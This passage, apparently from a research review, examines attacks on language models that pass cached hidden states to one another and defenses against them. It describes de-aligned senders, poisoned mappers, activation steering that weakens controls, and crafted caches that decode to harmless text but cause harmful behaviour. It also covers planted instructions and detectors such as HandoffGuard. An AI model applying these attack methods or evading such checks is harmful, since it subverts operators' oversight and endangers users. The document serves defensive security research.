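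Training a model to detect changes to its hidden states can weaken its other abilities. In the worst case, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The trained models were also easier to steer than the originals, so detection would help only if other software acted on the warning. Fonseca Rivera and Africa suggest that a model's ability to report a change does not affect how it computes its answer. They propose training models to answer correctly despite such changes.

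Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what such reports mean in models without this training. Earlier experiments included only normal and steered runs, so a model could do well by reporting anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added runs in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its activations. In these runs, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that their activations had been changed. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, neither model could reliably distinguish a manipulated prompt from changed activations.

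A general alarm could still help an operator, but unusual prompts from honest senders might also set it off. The objection applies less directly to Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models, which had special training and learned to ignore random noise. Singh and colleagues also expect that models could learn the distinction.

Some models partly resist steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models off topic in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* and found that the models sometimes stopped, wrote something like "wait, that's not right", and returned to the question. Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. This is too rare to serve as a defense. An answer that is wrong but on topic would probably be harder for the model to detect. McKenzie and colleagues also point out that the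 model can't distinguish hostile steering from an operator's own safety measures.

Building control into a model during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, has not solved the problem either. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a way to do this, but an attacker who could subtract the relevant direction from the model's activations weakened the control about as much as they weakened ordinary steering added after training.

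### Translating a cache back into text

A receiver could also turn the cache into text that a person or a filter can read. Fonseca Rivera and Africa cite two projects, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, that train language models to describe activations in words. Asif and colleagues' results suggest that caches contain enough information for this. Without their transform, a trained decoder recovered private inputs in 76% to 90% of cases. Baser and colleagues found that a cache still reveals the prompt after passing through a mapper.

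Privacy and inspection conflict here, because a transform that makes a cache harder to decode also makes it harder to inspect.

A correct translation could also miss the attack. An honest sender and a de-aligned one may read the same request, so a decoder that recovers the request would give the same text for both. The receiver complies with the de-aligned sender's version because the two models encoded that text differently. An attacker with write access could also search for a cache that translates into harmless text but has a harmful effect, just as attackers found caches that the learned sanitizer accepted.

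### Reading the original text again

The receiver can most reliably remove the handoff's effects by prefilling the original text itself and ignoring the sender's cache. A de-aligned sender, a poisoned mapper or altered numbers then have no effect on the answer. On AlpacaFarm, Meta-SecAlign-8B follows 0.4% of planted instructions when it does this, instead of up to 44.2%.

Native reading doesn't stop attacks that already work through text. Qwen3-32B still answers 18.8% of HarmBench requests when it reads them itself. The receiver also needs the genuine text. A dishonest sender who supplies the text can change the words, but the receiver's text-based training and filters then apply again.

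The drawback of native reading is that the operator loses the prefill time that using a received state would save. Baser and colleagues report that NVIDIA's mapper makes prefill 2.7 to 25 times faster. Heo and colleagues measured 7.0 seconds for Qwen3-32B to prefill a long conversation, and native reading takes that long at every switch to that model. On long prompts, HandoffGuard takes 3.6% to 8.2% as long as the receiver's own prefill, which would be roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds here.

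With shorter texts, there may be little or no time to save. In Qu and colleagues' server, NVIDIA's type of mapper took longer than prefill at about 8,000 tokens. In one of Brito and Baquero's baselines, a single model read all the evidence for each HiddenBench question directly. It answered 18 of 65 questions correctly, taking an estimated 0.69 seconds per question. The team that shared caches answered 22 correctly, taking 2.38 seconds per question. The difference of four correct answers could be chance, so the single model, which is simpler and safer, may have been equally accurate in less than a third of the time.

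In other systems, such as LatentMAS, the receiver can't reread everything because agents pass on latent steps that have no written form. A receiver that reads only the original question loses whatever those steps contributed and has to do that reasoning itself.

Recomputing only part of the cache is a compromise between speed and accuracy. *Budgeted Cache Repair for Cross-Context KV-Cache Reuse* (2026) tested this for caches reused in a new context. Plain reuse was 7.63 times as fast as full computation but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 13.7 points. Recomputing a fixed share of the cache restored full accuracy on GSM8K and was still 2.85 times as fast as full computation. On MMLU, it recovered only part of the loss.

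The study involved no attacker, and accuracy is not a good guide to security. When Zhang and colleagues tested HijackKV, the attacker's chosen answer still appeared in more than 10% of cases after the system had recomputed 80% of the reused entries.

An operator who delegates reading to save money could instead have the cheaper model return only the relevant passages as text, which the main model would then read itself. An attacker could still plant an instruction in those passages, and the cheaper model might leave out something important. But the main model's training against injected instructions would apply to everything it received.
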